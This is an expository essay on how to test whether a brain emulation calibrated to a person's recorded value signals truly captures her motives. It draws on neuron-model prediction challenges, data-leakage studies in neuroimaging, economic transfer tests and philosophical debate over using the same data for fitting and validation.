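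They also found that simulated connectivity could be more reliable, and more specific to the person, than the recorded connectivity it was supposed to match. This can happen because the model smooths out noise, but also because both simulations of a person contain the same map of her anatomy, which would make them resemble each other even if the scans had added little. High reliability is therefore necessary for a model of an individual but not enough, since an emulation could be perfectly reliable while giving a person the same wrong appetite after every scan.

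Poor reliability across scans would be a serious warning for anyone calibrating an emulation to value signals. If fitting the emulation to a person's Monday scan gives it different tastes than fitting it to their Thursday scan, either the person's tastes changed or the recordings do not determine them. A close match to each scan separately cannot show which.

### What "validation" means in this field

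Researchers who model whole brains sometimes use "validation" for fitting a model's parameters to data, which should be called calibration here. *Towards an efficient validation of dynamical whole-brain models* (Wischnewski et al., 2022) compares several algorithms for finding the best parameters, based on how closely the resulting models matched the functional connectivity of 105 people and how much computing time the algorithms needed. This is validation in the sense that it compares a model with data. But a reader told that an emulation had been "validated" against a man's value signals might reasonably think the signals were new to it, when in this literature they may be the ones used to set its parameters.

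## How different must held-out recordings be from the fitted ones?

A held-out recording can only test the mechanisms that were active when it was made, so holding out some of the after-lunch recordings would not reveal $g$, the effect of the woman's hunger. The held-out recordings need to differ from the calibration data in whatever respect the emulation is supposed to handle. To test a claim about motives, they usually need to involve a change in the person's state or circumstances, as well as new snacks.

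The table lists six kinds of held-out recording, starting with those closest to the calibration data.

| Held-out recordings | What a pass counts against | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later moments of the same trial | The model only reproduces the moments used in the fit | Noise and mood that last the whole trial |
| New trials in the same session | The model matched the noise of particular trials | Anything peculiar to that day |
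| New stimuli | The model stores one answer per stimulus | Mechanisms that neither set of stimuli engages |
| A new bodily state or task | Settings that matter only in that state are arbitrary defaults | Errors in the brain model and the forward model that cancel out |
| Another recording method | The match depends on quirks of one instrument or its forward model | Behaviour in conditions that neither method recorded |
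| A perturbation | The model has the right activity for the wrong causal reasons | Responses to other kinds of perturbation |

The order is only rough. Electrode recordings made after the same lunch could be used to detect a bad forward model, but not to test the effects of hunger. How different two kinds of recording are also depends on which mechanisms each one engages, and modellers may not know that in advance.

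### Predicting the next twenty seconds

People who model single neurons have tested their models on unseen data for years, because they can inject the same current into a cell many times and record its spikes. In 2009 the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility held a competition to predict such spikes, and Gerstner and Naud reported the results. According to *Parameter Estimation of Two Spiking Neuron Models With Meta-Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, the aim was to compare models and fitting methods on the same recordings.

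*A stimulus-dependent spike threshold is an optimal neural coder* describes the first of the four challenges. The organisers injected a 60-second current 13 times into cells from the touch area of a rat's cortex. They published the whole current and the first 39 seconds of each response, and withheld the spikes from the last 21 seconds to score the entries.

This test was very secure, but the held-out recording closely resembled the one used for fitting. The current began with simple steps and a burst of white noise, and from 17.5 seconds onwards it imitated the irregular input that a cell receives in a living brain. Entrants therefore had more than 20 seconds of this irregular current, with the cell's responses, before predicting the responses to another 21 seconds of it. *Parameter estimation of neuron models using in-vitro and in-vivo electrophysiological data* later used test data even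 more similar to the fitted data, taking 10.5 seconds of the published part for fitting and the next 10 for testing.

A neuron doesn't fire at exactly the same moments each time it receives the same current, so even a perfect model would miss some spikes. *Temporal derivative computation in the dorsal raphe network* uses a score that allows for this:

$$M = \frac{2\,n_{dm}}{n_{dd} + n_{mm}}$$

Here $n_{dm}$ counts the model's spikes that fall within 8 milliseconds of the neuron's, $n_{dd}$ counts the same coincidences between repeats of the neuron's response, and $n_{mm}$ counts them between repeats of the model's. If two repeats from the neuron share 80 spikes, as do two repeats from the model, but the model and the neuron share only 60, the score is $120/160 = 0.75$. It would be 1 if the model and the neuron also shared 80, because the score allows for variation between repeats. A test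 of an emulation's value signals needs a similar allowance, because a person's own responses differ from one viewing to the next.

Good models perform well when held-out recordings differ this much from the fitted ones. In *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models*, a simple model of ten rat cells had an average score of 0.79 on an unseen current, where predicted spikes had to fall within 4 milliseconds of recorded ones. Increasing the calibration data from 100 to 120 seconds left the score at 0.79.

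The kind of calibration data can matter more. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* compared a standard model of six neurons with one that had a more realistic firing threshold. When fitted to the main training recordings, the standard model scored 0.76 on the test current and the more realistic one scored 0.83. When fitted to recordings meant for measuring how firing rate depends on input, they scored 0.49 and 0.75. Using the less realistic threshold therefore lowered the score by 0.07 with the first set of calibration data and by 0.26 with the second.

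### Steps, ramps and noise

In *Effective Stimuli for Constructing Reliable Neuron Models*, Druckmann, Berger and colleagues (2011) asked which currents produce models that can predict a cell's response to other currents. They injected three kinds of current into cortical cells from rats and mice: steps, which jumped to a new level and stayed there for two seconds; ramps, which rose steadily for two seconds; and noise, which fluctuated rapidly.

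Druckmann and colleagues modeled each cell with eight kinds of ion channel and 11 free parameters. An algorithm searched for parameter settings that reproduced features of the recorded response, such as the number of spikes and their width. They kept every setting that came within two standard deviations of the cell's average on each feature, then tested those models on the other currents without changing them.

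These are the results for one rat cell. Errors are in standard deviations of the cell's own variation, and lower is better. The last column scores spike timing in response to a second type of noise, and the best score is 1.

| Current used for calibration | Error on steps | Error on ramps | Timing score on new noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.74 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Ramps | 2.38 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
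| Steps and ramps | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Noise | 2.58 | 2.92 | 0.95 |

The models calibrated on noise were the best at predicting new noise and the worst at predicting steps and ramps. A team that tested only on noise would have picked the wrong models, even though the test noise had a different average and spread from the calibration noise.

Druckmann and colleagues attribute the differences to the ion channels' response times, which range from less than a millisecond to hundreds of milliseconds. Noise changes too quickly to activate the slow channels properly. A ramp rises so gradually that the fast sodium channels partly shut down before the first spike. A step has a sudden jump and a long plateau, so it engages both fast and slow channels. If a current barely activates a channel, the recording hardly constrains that channel's parameters, much as the after-lunch recordings left $g$ undetermined.

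The noise was the most lifelike of the three currents, so realism is a poor guide to which data are good for calibration. Realistic recordings of a woman's ordinary day might still leave most of her motivational settings undetermined.

How different two kinds of recording are for this purpose also depends on which one is used for calibration. Models calibrated on steps predicted ramps fairly well, but those calibrated on ramps predicted steps badly. Adding more ramps to the calibration data improved predictions of other ramps but not of steps. The four other cells showed broadly the same pattern. Modellers therefore need to ask, for each pair of recordings, what the test would engage that the calibration data did not.

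A close fit helps somewhat in choosing a model. In *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, models with lower calibration errors tended to better predict responses to a noisy current they had not been fitted to. But there were notable exceptions in both directions, including models that fitted closely but predicted poorly.

New stimuli can also expose rare, strange failures. *Experimentally-constrained biophysical models of tonic and burst firing modes in thalamocortical neurons* describes models of cells in the thalamus that were fitted to responses to current steps and tested on current ramps. On the ramps, 1.2 per cent of the models fired repeated bursts, which the real cells had never done. The researchers discarded those models, so the ramps are no longer an independent test of the remaining ones.

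### From natural videos to moving dots

A model of thousands of neurons can also be tested on new stimuli. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. They trained its shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of recordings from each.

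The tests included new natural videos, still photographs and four kinds of artificial pattern that had not appeared in training, such as flashing dots and drifting striped patches. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, then divided it by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings.

For the striped patches, the models with the shared core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. Wang and colleagues also measured each neuron's preferred orientation in the living mouse and in the model. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest tuning, the median difference was 4 degrees.

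The network could not have succeeded on moving dots merely by storing responses to particular videos. This success is much better evidence that it captured how these neurons process images than success on more videos would have been. Some of the success must reflect what mouse brains have in common, since the core came from other mice. That helps when the aim is to predict a mouse's vision, but a test of one woman's tastes would still need the comparison with other people.

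### Pricing unfamiliar lotteries

The most relevant evidence on human valuation comes from economics and involves no brain recordings. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) collected data from 44 groups of people who had priced simple lotteries. Each price was the guaranteed sum a person considered as good as the lottery, for example 3 dollars for an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing.

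They compared economic models with more flexible ones. The economic models assume a particular form for how people combine prizes and probabilities. Expected utility theory weights the subjective value of each prize by its probability, and prospect theory also allows for people distorting the probabilities. The flexible models were general-purpose machine learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

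When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to some of a group's answers and tested them on other answers from the same group, the flexible models had the lower error in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the error of the best model fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means the transferred model did as well as that best model. Across all 1,892 pairs of groups, the middle 90 per cent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest, which is more flexible, often transferred well, but when it failed its errors were much larger.

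Overfitting to the habits of each group doesn't fully explain this. In data from 30 countries where people priced almost the same lotteries, all the models transferred about equally well between countries. But when Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to one lottery and tested them on another, the economic models did far better than the flexible ones. The flexible models did much worse on new questions than on new people answering the old ones.

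Andrews and colleagues illustrate the reason with a small example. A group prices an even chance of 10 dollars at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained on that answer alone predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. An expected utility model can fit it by assuming that $z$ dollars have a subjective value of $z^a$, with

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^a = 3^a, \qquad a \approx 0.58$$

The two models fitted the first answer equally well, but their predictions differ for a lottery that pays 20 dollars with a probability of one tenth and 10 dollars otherwise. People price this lottery at 11 dollars. The expected utility model predicts a little under 11, while the tree still predicts 3, which is less than the smallest possible prize.

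The gap was largest when the calibration data were narrow. Three of the groups had priced lotteries in which only the probabilities varied, not the prizes. When models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error on other groups averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when they were trained on one of the remaining groups. Training on three groups instead of one reduced the economic models' advantage.

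Andrews and colleagues also found that the flexible models transferred worse when tuned on held-out answers from the training group than when left at their default settings. Choosing a model's settings using held-out data that closely resemble the fitted data can therefore make the model less accurate on data that differ more.

All these predictions were about groups, and the models had no information about who was answering, so the results don't show how well a model of one person would transfer. They do suggest that an emulation needs some tests on choices outside the range used to calibrate it. An emulation constrained by its wiring, as an economic model is constrained by its theory, might pass. One that had only been tuned until it matched her answers would be more likely to fail, as the random forest did.

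### A new state, or a new instrument

There is less evidence about changes of bodily state. Wang and colleagues gave their network each mouse's running speed and pupil size, which partly track alertness, but they did not test it on mice in a new state such as thirst. The closest parallel is the change from rest to touch that ruled out most versions of Isbister and colleagues' cortex model.

Held-out recordings made with a different method can reveal errors that cancel out in the fitted ones. An emulation calibrated to BOLD signals might match them because an error in its neurons cancels an error in the forward model's account of blood flow. Electrode signals depend on a different forward model, so the two errors would be unlikely to cancel there as well.

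Wang and colleagues trained their network only on neural activity, then compared it with anatomy. One mouse's brain was later imaged with an electron microscope, so they could check whether the numbers fitted to each neuron could help identify its physical type. A simple classifier using those numbers picked the correct type out of 11 with an average accuracy of 32 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. Neurons of different types lie at different depths, and recordings get noisier with depth, so they also tried a classifier that used depth alone. Adding the fitted numbers improved it.

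The classifier learned from neurons whose types were already known, so this result is weaker than predicting the anatomy without that information. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* reports a similar check for a model of the eye's input to the midbrain. The model's fitted positions in the visual field lined up with the physical layout of the recorded nerve endings.

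Comparisons between methods can mislead if modellers treat a fitted parameter as a measurement. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that, in the network used for the electron microscope mouse, the fitted position of a neuron's view tended to lie closer to the centre of the screen than the position experimenters had measured. When the researchers showed the network the experimenters' stimuli and calculated the position in the usual way, the result closely matched the measured position. Modellers should likewise assess an emulation's values by offering it the choices they offered the person, not by looking for a parameter that represents, say, a liking for chocolate.

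### Switching off part of the cortex

Testing a model on recordings made during perturbations can reverse the conclusion drawn from recordings more like the fitted ones. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, first with simulated circuits whose wiring they knew. Optogenetics uses light to activate or silence chosen types of neuron.

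Each circuit had two areas, A and B, with 250 neurons each. After a stimulus, both areas became active on about half of the trials and stayed quiet on the others. B sent connections back to A in only one of the two circuits. Sourmpis and colleagues had tuned the circuits so that each neuron's average activity was almost the same in both. Ordinary recordings therefore contained little evidence about whether A depended on B, just as passive recordings in García Alanis and colleagues' system contained none about the gain.

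They fitted two kinds of network to 1,000 trials from each circuit. In the generic network, any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The constrained network followed some biological rules. Its neurons fired spikes, each neuron either excited or inhibited all its targets, and inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area.

On 1,000 new ordinary trials, the generic network was slightly better, with a mismatch of 0.16 for the circuit without feedback, compared with 0.19 for the constrained network. When Sourmpis and colleagues simulated light that stimulated or silenced B, the generic network's mismatch rose to 1.15 and the constrained network's only to 0.25. The networks also predicted how much the light would change the share of trials on which A became active. Averaged over both circuits, the generic network was off by 48.5 percentage points and the constrained network by 7.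 In the generic network, silencing B made A active on every trial, while in the original circuits it changed the share by 3 points at most.

The network that modelled cause and effect less accurately would therefore have scored better in a held-out test on new trials. More trials of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the generic network already predicted them well.

Sourmpis and colleagues removed the biological rules one at a time to see which mattered. Performance fell most when they let a neuron both excite and inhibit others, and when they let inhibitory neurons connect to the other area. They had simulated silencing area B by stimulating its inhibitory neurons, so if those neurons wrongly connected to area A, the network would get even the first effect of the light wrong. Replacing spikes with smooth activity made no clear difference.

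They then fitted both kinds of network to recordings of 1,500 neurons from six areas of cortex in mice that had learned to lick a spout after a touch on the whisker. Experimenters had also silenced each area with light at different moments and recorded whether the mice still licked. Again, the generic network fitted new ordinary trials better but predicted the effects of silencing worse. Its predictions of the change in licking were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the constrained network.

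This advantage is much smaller than in the simulations, and the constrained network underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that their rules helped because they describe the connections of the cell types that the light acts on. The constrained network includes no dopamine, so it might do no better than the generic one at predicting the effect of a drug that alters dopamine. Modellers who want to claim that an emulation would respond to a missed meal or a medicine as the person did should test each perturbation separately.

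### How held-out recordings leak into the fit

Leakage weakens a validation test even when the held-out recordings are very different from the fitted ones. Leakage is any route by which information from held-out recordings reaches the calibration.

Held-out recordings made close in time to the fitted ones may not be independent of them, because measurements taken close together are often correlated. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) warned that analyses that treat such measurements as independent can be meaningless. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, he found that 12 per cent of the papers had treated dependent observations as independent.

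Suppose that the noise in a brain region drifts slowly, so that its correlation between one scan and the next is $\rho = 0.8$, and falls by the same factor with each further scan. Modellers calibrate on the odd-numbered scans and hold out the even-numbered ones. Someone who knew nothing about the woman could estimate the noise in each held-out scan from its two neighbours, and would account for a share

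$$\frac{2\rho^2}{1+\rho^2} = \frac{1.28}{1.64} \approx 0.78$$

of its variation. That is a correlation of about 0.88 with pure noise. A calibration method that follows the recording from scan to scan, as Lu and colleagues' filter does, could exploit this. If the latest calibration scan came ten scans before the held-out one, the share would fall to $\rho^{20}$, or about 1 per cent.

Selecting a brain region can also let held-out data influence the fit. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scanning runs to choose voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier correctly identified which judgement people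 were making in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers, the same procedure gave equivalent results. Some voxels of pure noise behave consistently in the odd and even runs by chance, and choosing voxels using all the runs favours them. When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy for the judgement fell to chance in the real scans too. They could still identify the object's category about 75 per cent of the time, so part of the original result was genuine.

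This mistake was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found it in at least one analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distorted analysis might be minor or the distortion small. An emulation project would make the same mistake if it searched all of a woman's sessions for the voxels that best track her ratings, and only then decided which sessions to hold out.

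The third route is through the forward model. Suppose the woman's real $g$ is 2 and the emulation's is 0. In the held-out session she is hungry and looks at three snacks with tastes of 1, 2 and 3. Her value signals are 3, 4 and 5, while the emulation gives 1, 2 and 3, so the test reveals that the emulation's appetite is missing.

But the baseline of a BOLD signal can shift between sessions, so the modellers might reasonably give the forward model a new baseline for each one. If they estimate it from the held-out responses, the best value adds 2 to every output, and the emulation matches perfectly. The adjustment was meant to correct for the scanner, but it has hidden the effect of hunger. If the session had included the film that she values at 3 in any state, the adjustment would have raised the emulation's signal for the film to 5, and no single baseline could have matched all the responses.

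### How much leakage adds

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the effect of leakage by introducing it on purpose. They predicted young people's age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test from functional connectivity at rest. They first selected the 5 per cent of connections most useful for the prediction, and in one leaky version they included the test participants in this selection. In another, they duplicated a fifth of the participants, so that the same person could appear in both the training and the test data.

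The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores in one of their four datasets, which had between 424 and 605 participants.

| What they predicted | No leakage | Connections selected with test data | A fifth of participants duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Leakage inflated performance most where the true predictive signal was weakest. Connectivity essentially could not predict attention problems, but when connections were selected using the test data, it appeared to predict them better than it predicted reasoning without leakage. The leaky models also gave weight to different connections, so they would have misled anyone using them to learn which parts of the brain matter. Leaky selection had the least effect in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 participants.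 Calibration to one person's value signals would be closer to the opposite extreme, with a weak signal and few trials.

Some kinds of leakage barely changed the scores or lowered them. Placing members of one family in both the training and the test data had almost no effect in the full datasets. Using the training and test participants together to adjust for differences between scanning sites changed the correlations by 0.01 at most. Removing the influence of other personal characteristics in the same way lowered them by 0.02 to 0.09 in this dataset. These corrections are the study's closest parallel to estimating a forward model's settings from held-out data. They suggest that the direction of the error can be hard to guess, so modellers can't correct a leaky test by subtracting a standard amount from its score.

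Even a test without leakage can overstate how well a model works if the held-out data are too similar to the data used to fit it. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a public challenge to detect autism from brain scans, in which the organisers kept the test set private. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.80. After the challenge closed, the organisers tested them on scans from a hospital or laboratory that had not contributed to the original data, and the score fell to 0.72.

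## Is it always wrong to use the same data for fitting and testing?

Modellers who hold out twenty of the woman's sixty recorded responses will probably set the parameters less accurately than if they calibrated on all sixty. If they could also use the same sixty to show that the emulation has her motives, they would not need to hold any out.

Many scientists think you cannot use the same data for both fitting and testing. The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2016) point out in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change told climate modellers in 2013 that they cannot evaluate a model by the quantities they tuned. Steele and Werndl think a blanket rule like this is wrong. They are right about simple models, but their argument is much harder to apply to an emulation.

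### Worrall's defence of the rule

The philosopher John Worrall has defended the rule in detail. He notes that a theory usually has a core claim and some free parameters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he argues that evidence used to set a parameter supports the resulting version of the theory only if the core has independent support. One of his examples is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. On Worrall's account, the pattern then supports that wavelength on the assumption that light is a wave, but does not support the assumption. If the same wavelength correctly predicted the result of a different experiment, that result would support both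 the wavelength and the assumption.

Data are use-novel if they played no part in setting the parameters. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it does not matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. All the woman's recordings will be older than her emulation, but they can still test it if nobody used them to build it.

A small example from Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, shows the rule working perfectly. Two formulas relate a quantity $z$ to $x$ and $y$:

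$$z = ax + by + c \qquad\qquad z = dx + ey^2 + f$$

Each formula has three free numbers, so it can be set to match three data points exactly. For a fourth point, the first formula predicts 10 and the second about 11.1. The observed value is 10, which rules out the second formula. If every setting of both formulas seemed equally likely at the start, only the fourth point gave a reason to prefer one formula over the other.

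The example depends on data without noise. Noisy measurements never completely rule out a setting, and each new data point slightly changes which settings look best, so there is no moment when calibration ends and testing begins.

### When a guaranteed fit is still good evidence

Data can support a hypothesis built to fit them, though some philosophers have gone further than Worrall and denied this on the grounds that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who calculates the average of her students' test scores. Her method would have produced a claim that fitted any set of scores, but the scores are still excellent evidence for the average she announces, because the method could hardly have produced a false one.

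Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, argues that what matters is whether a test was severe. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and would very probably have fit it less well had it been false. The teacher's average meets this standard. The standard isn't met if a researcher compares dozens of childhood experiences with dozens of adult habits and reports only the strongest correlations, because chance alone would probably have produced some strong ones. Mayo therefore rejects both the view that double use never matters and the view that it always does.

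By her standard, the same recordings can severely test one claim and hardly test another. Suppose the woman saw the picture of chocolate many times, and the modellers adjust the emulation until it gives her average response of 0.8 per cent. The recordings are strong evidence that her average response in that session was about 0.8 per cent, but very weak evidence that the emulation is drawn to chocolate for the same reasons as she is, because calibration would probably have produced the same match even if the reasons were different.

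Mayo (2020) also concluded that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Held-out recordings made after lunch, for example, would be use-novel but could not test the effect of hunger.

### What outsiders can learn from a prediction

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a flawed method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers.

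Penny's successful prediction gives no extra reason to believe her theory if Annie arrives at the same one, or if other scientists can inspect both theories and correct for their flexibility. Hitchcock and Sober make this correction with a score that doesn't depend on who predicted the data. It is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model's best parameter settings, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If Annie's model has a log probability of −40 and ten parameters, it scores −50. If Penny's has a log probability of −44 and three parameters, it scores −47, which is higher despite the worse fit.

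Penny's prediction becomes valuable when other people don't know the theories or how the scientists built them. Someone buying an emulation from a company would be in this position. The company's own engineers might not be much better off, because an emulation's number of parameters is a poor guide to its flexibility.

Prediction may also have a disadvantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated if the theory was designed to fit them. A company that had publicly predicted a woman's held-out responses would have a reason to tamper with those recordings, but it would not have that reason if it could adjust the emulation to fit them.

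### Five to one against the perfect match

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that on a Bayesian account, scientists can properly use the same data to set a model's parameters and to support the model. They treat a model with free parameters as a family of specific models, one for each setting. Calibration compares the members of a family with each other. The same data can also favour one whole family over another, depending on how probable the data are, on average, under each family's members.

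Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. A rigid model with no free parameters gave the observed outcome a probability of 1/2. A tunable model has ten settings, each of which makes a different outcome certain. Before the experiment there was no reason to prefer any setting, so each has a prior weight of 1/10. The probability that the tunable model gave the observed outcome is therefore

$$\frac{1}{10} \times 1 + \frac{9}{10} \times 0 = \frac{1}{10}$$

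After tuning, the tunable model matches the outcome perfectly, but the data favour the rigid model by 1/2 to 1/10, or five to one. Comparing the rigid model's 1/2 with the best setting's 1 would wrongly favour the tunable model by two to one, because it ignores the nine settings that would have been wrong.

The outcome identified the tunable model's best setting and also counted against the model as a whole. Suppose the experimenters repeat the experiment and get the same outcome each time. The tuned setting predicts every repeat with certainty, while the rigid model gives each a probability of 1/2. The rigid model's lead falls to 2.5 to one after the second outcome and 1.25 to one after the third. After the fourth, the tunable model leads by 1.6 to one. The final ratio is the same whichever outcome the modellers call calibration data, because the averaging already accounts for the tuning.

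A tunable model can even gain support from the data that tuned it. If earlier knowledge had given the successful setting a weight of 3/5, the model would have given the data an average probability of 3/5, slightly higher than the rigid model's 1/2. An emulation could benefit this way if the modellers already had some reason to expect, from the woman's wiring map, that hunger strongly affects her food-value neurons, and calibration then found a strong effect. But they would have to form that expectation before looking at her responses. Steele and Werndl warn that if the data have already influenced the prior weights, using them again would count the same evidence twice.

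Steele and Werndl also distinguish incremental confirmation, where the data raise confidence in a model, from absolute confirmation, where confidence is now high enough. If a model had a 1 in 100 chance of being right and the data are five times as probable under it as under the alternatives, its probability rises only to about 5 per cent. A family deciding whether an emulation wants what their mother wanted would need absolute confirmation, but Steele and Werndl's defence of double use is mainly about the incremental kind.

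### Cross-validation keeps part of the rule

In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl show that whether the same data can be used for both fitting and testing depends on the statistical method. Bayesian methods and ordinary hypothesis tests give no special status to use-novel data, meaning data that weren't used to fit the model. Cross-validation does, because it repeatedly leaves out some of the data, fits the model to the rest and predicts what was left out. But every data point contributes to both the final fit and the assessment, so cross-validation still breaks the rule against double use.

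They compare a formula that uses two variables with a simpler one that uses only the first. On six data points, the two-variable formula fits slightly better, with an average squared error of 84.8 compared with 86.3. When they leave out each point in turn, the two-variable formula misses that point by 19.0 on average and the simpler one by 13.8. Cross-validation therefore selects the simpler formula, even though it fits less closely. Hitchcock and Sober use a closely related score, which leaves out no data but penalizes parameters to correct for having already used the data.

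These methods assume that future data will come from the same source as the existing data, so cross-validation on the woman's after-lunch responses would not show what the emulation does when hungry.

### A climate model tuned to past warming

Climate scientists face a similar problem to brain modellers, because they have one planet, one historical record and many uncertain parameters. In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (2020), Mauritsen and Roeckner openly describe how a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology adjusted its model to match the warming that thermometers had recorded.

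After correcting several programming errors, the team found that the model had become far too sensitive to carbon dioxide. Doubling the amount in its atmosphere would eventually have warmed it by about 7 °C, roughly twice as much as the previous version. That version had already warmed more than the real planet over the twentieth century, so the new one was bound to warm too much as well.

They aimed for a sensitivity of about 3 °C. The most effective adjustment increased how much the rising air in shallow tropical clouds mixes with the air around it. With more mixing, fewer low clouds disappeared as the climate warmed, so the model reflected more sunlight. The final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C. They ran 100 simulations of the historical period with one version of the model and 10 with another, and on average these followed the recorded warming very well.

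This match shows that the model can reproduce the recorded warming with settings its developers consider physically acceptable. A failure to match it would have been a serious problem. But the match gives little independent support for a sensitivity near 3 °C, because the team chose that value partly to get the warming right. Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match to past warming a "necessary, but insufficient test" for projections of the future.

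One reason is that two errors can cancel. Tiny particles called aerosols, many of them from pollution, cool the planet by an uncertain amount. A model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can still match past warming if its aerosols cool too strongly. It would then be wrong about future warming if carbon dioxide rises but pollution does not.

Mauritsen and Roeckner tested this with a much simpler model. With a sensitivity of 7 °C, it warmed by about half a degree too much. More than doubling the cooling from aerosols made the overall warming roughly right, but the simulated planet was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The shape of the warming curve was therefore still evidence after the team had tuned the total warming, because their adjustments could not produce every shape. It was weaker evidence than a real prediction, since they already knew the curve.

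The same could happen with appetite. Modellers might calibrate an emulation to the woman's average interest in food over a day. If they made the effects of hunger and fullness both too strong, the average might still be right, but the emulation's interest would rise too much before lunch and fall too much afterwards. Comparing the emulation with her recorded pattern over the day could reveal the error, even though that pattern comes from the same recordings as the average.

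Known results can also influence a model without formal tuning. When the Hamburg scientists built the previous version, they avoided changing parameters they thought would alter how clouds respond to warming. For a long time they also saw no need to add some aerosol effects, because the simulated warming already looked reasonable. In a survey of 23 climate modelling centres that Mauritsen and Roeckner cite, 35 per cent said twentieth-century warming was an important target during development, and 30 per cent said they did not consider it at all. Someone who saw only the finished models could not tell which match to the record was more impressive.

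### Frisch's reply

The philosopher Mathias Frisch rejects both the ban on double use and Steele and Werndl's answer to it. In *Model Tuning and Predictivism* (2014), he argues that successful predictions sometimes support a model more strongly than a fit does, and that tuned climate models are such a case. His reason, given in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014), is that successful prediction can be evidence that a model has good features that are "epistemically opaque", meaning hard to detect in any other way.

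Suppose half of all candidate emulations have the right mechanism for hunger and half have a wrong one, and inspection can't distinguish them. If calibration makes all of them match the recordings used for fitting, that match is no evidence that an emulation has the right mechanism. If 80 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones then predict a held-out session recorded when the woman is hungry, an emulation that predicts it is four times as likely to have the right mechanism as a wrong one.

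Steele and Werndl could accept this calculation, since it is Bayesian too. Someone who knew how probable every recording was under each mechanism could weigh all the data together, without needing to know which had been held out. Frisch's argument matters when nobody knows those probabilities. Nobody knows them for large climate models, and they would be even harder to know for an emulation.

### The average that nobody can calculate

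To apply the Bayesian defence to an emulation $M$ and a set of recordings $D$, modellers would need the probability of the recordings averaged over every parameter setting $\theta$:

$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

Here $p(\theta \mid M)$ is the prior weight of each setting. In the five-to-one example, the integral was a sum of ten terms. For an emulation with only a thousand unknown parameters, each either high or low, the sum would have $2^{1000}$ terms, or about $10^{301}$. A detailed emulation of a human brain could have trillions of unknown parameters.

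Modellers can often estimate an average from a sample. But if only one setting in a billion matches the woman's responses well, a random sample of a million would almost certainly miss every good match. Better sampling methods work for models with fewer parameters. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the prior weights, and the result could depend heavily on that choice.

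Steele and Werndl point out that to show that data support a model outright, and not just over a named rival, scientists need to know how probable the data would be if none of their models were right. An emulation could have the wrong motives in countless ways that nobody has described. If calibration would make most of these faulty emulations match the recorded signals too, a match is almost no evidence that the emulation has the right motives.

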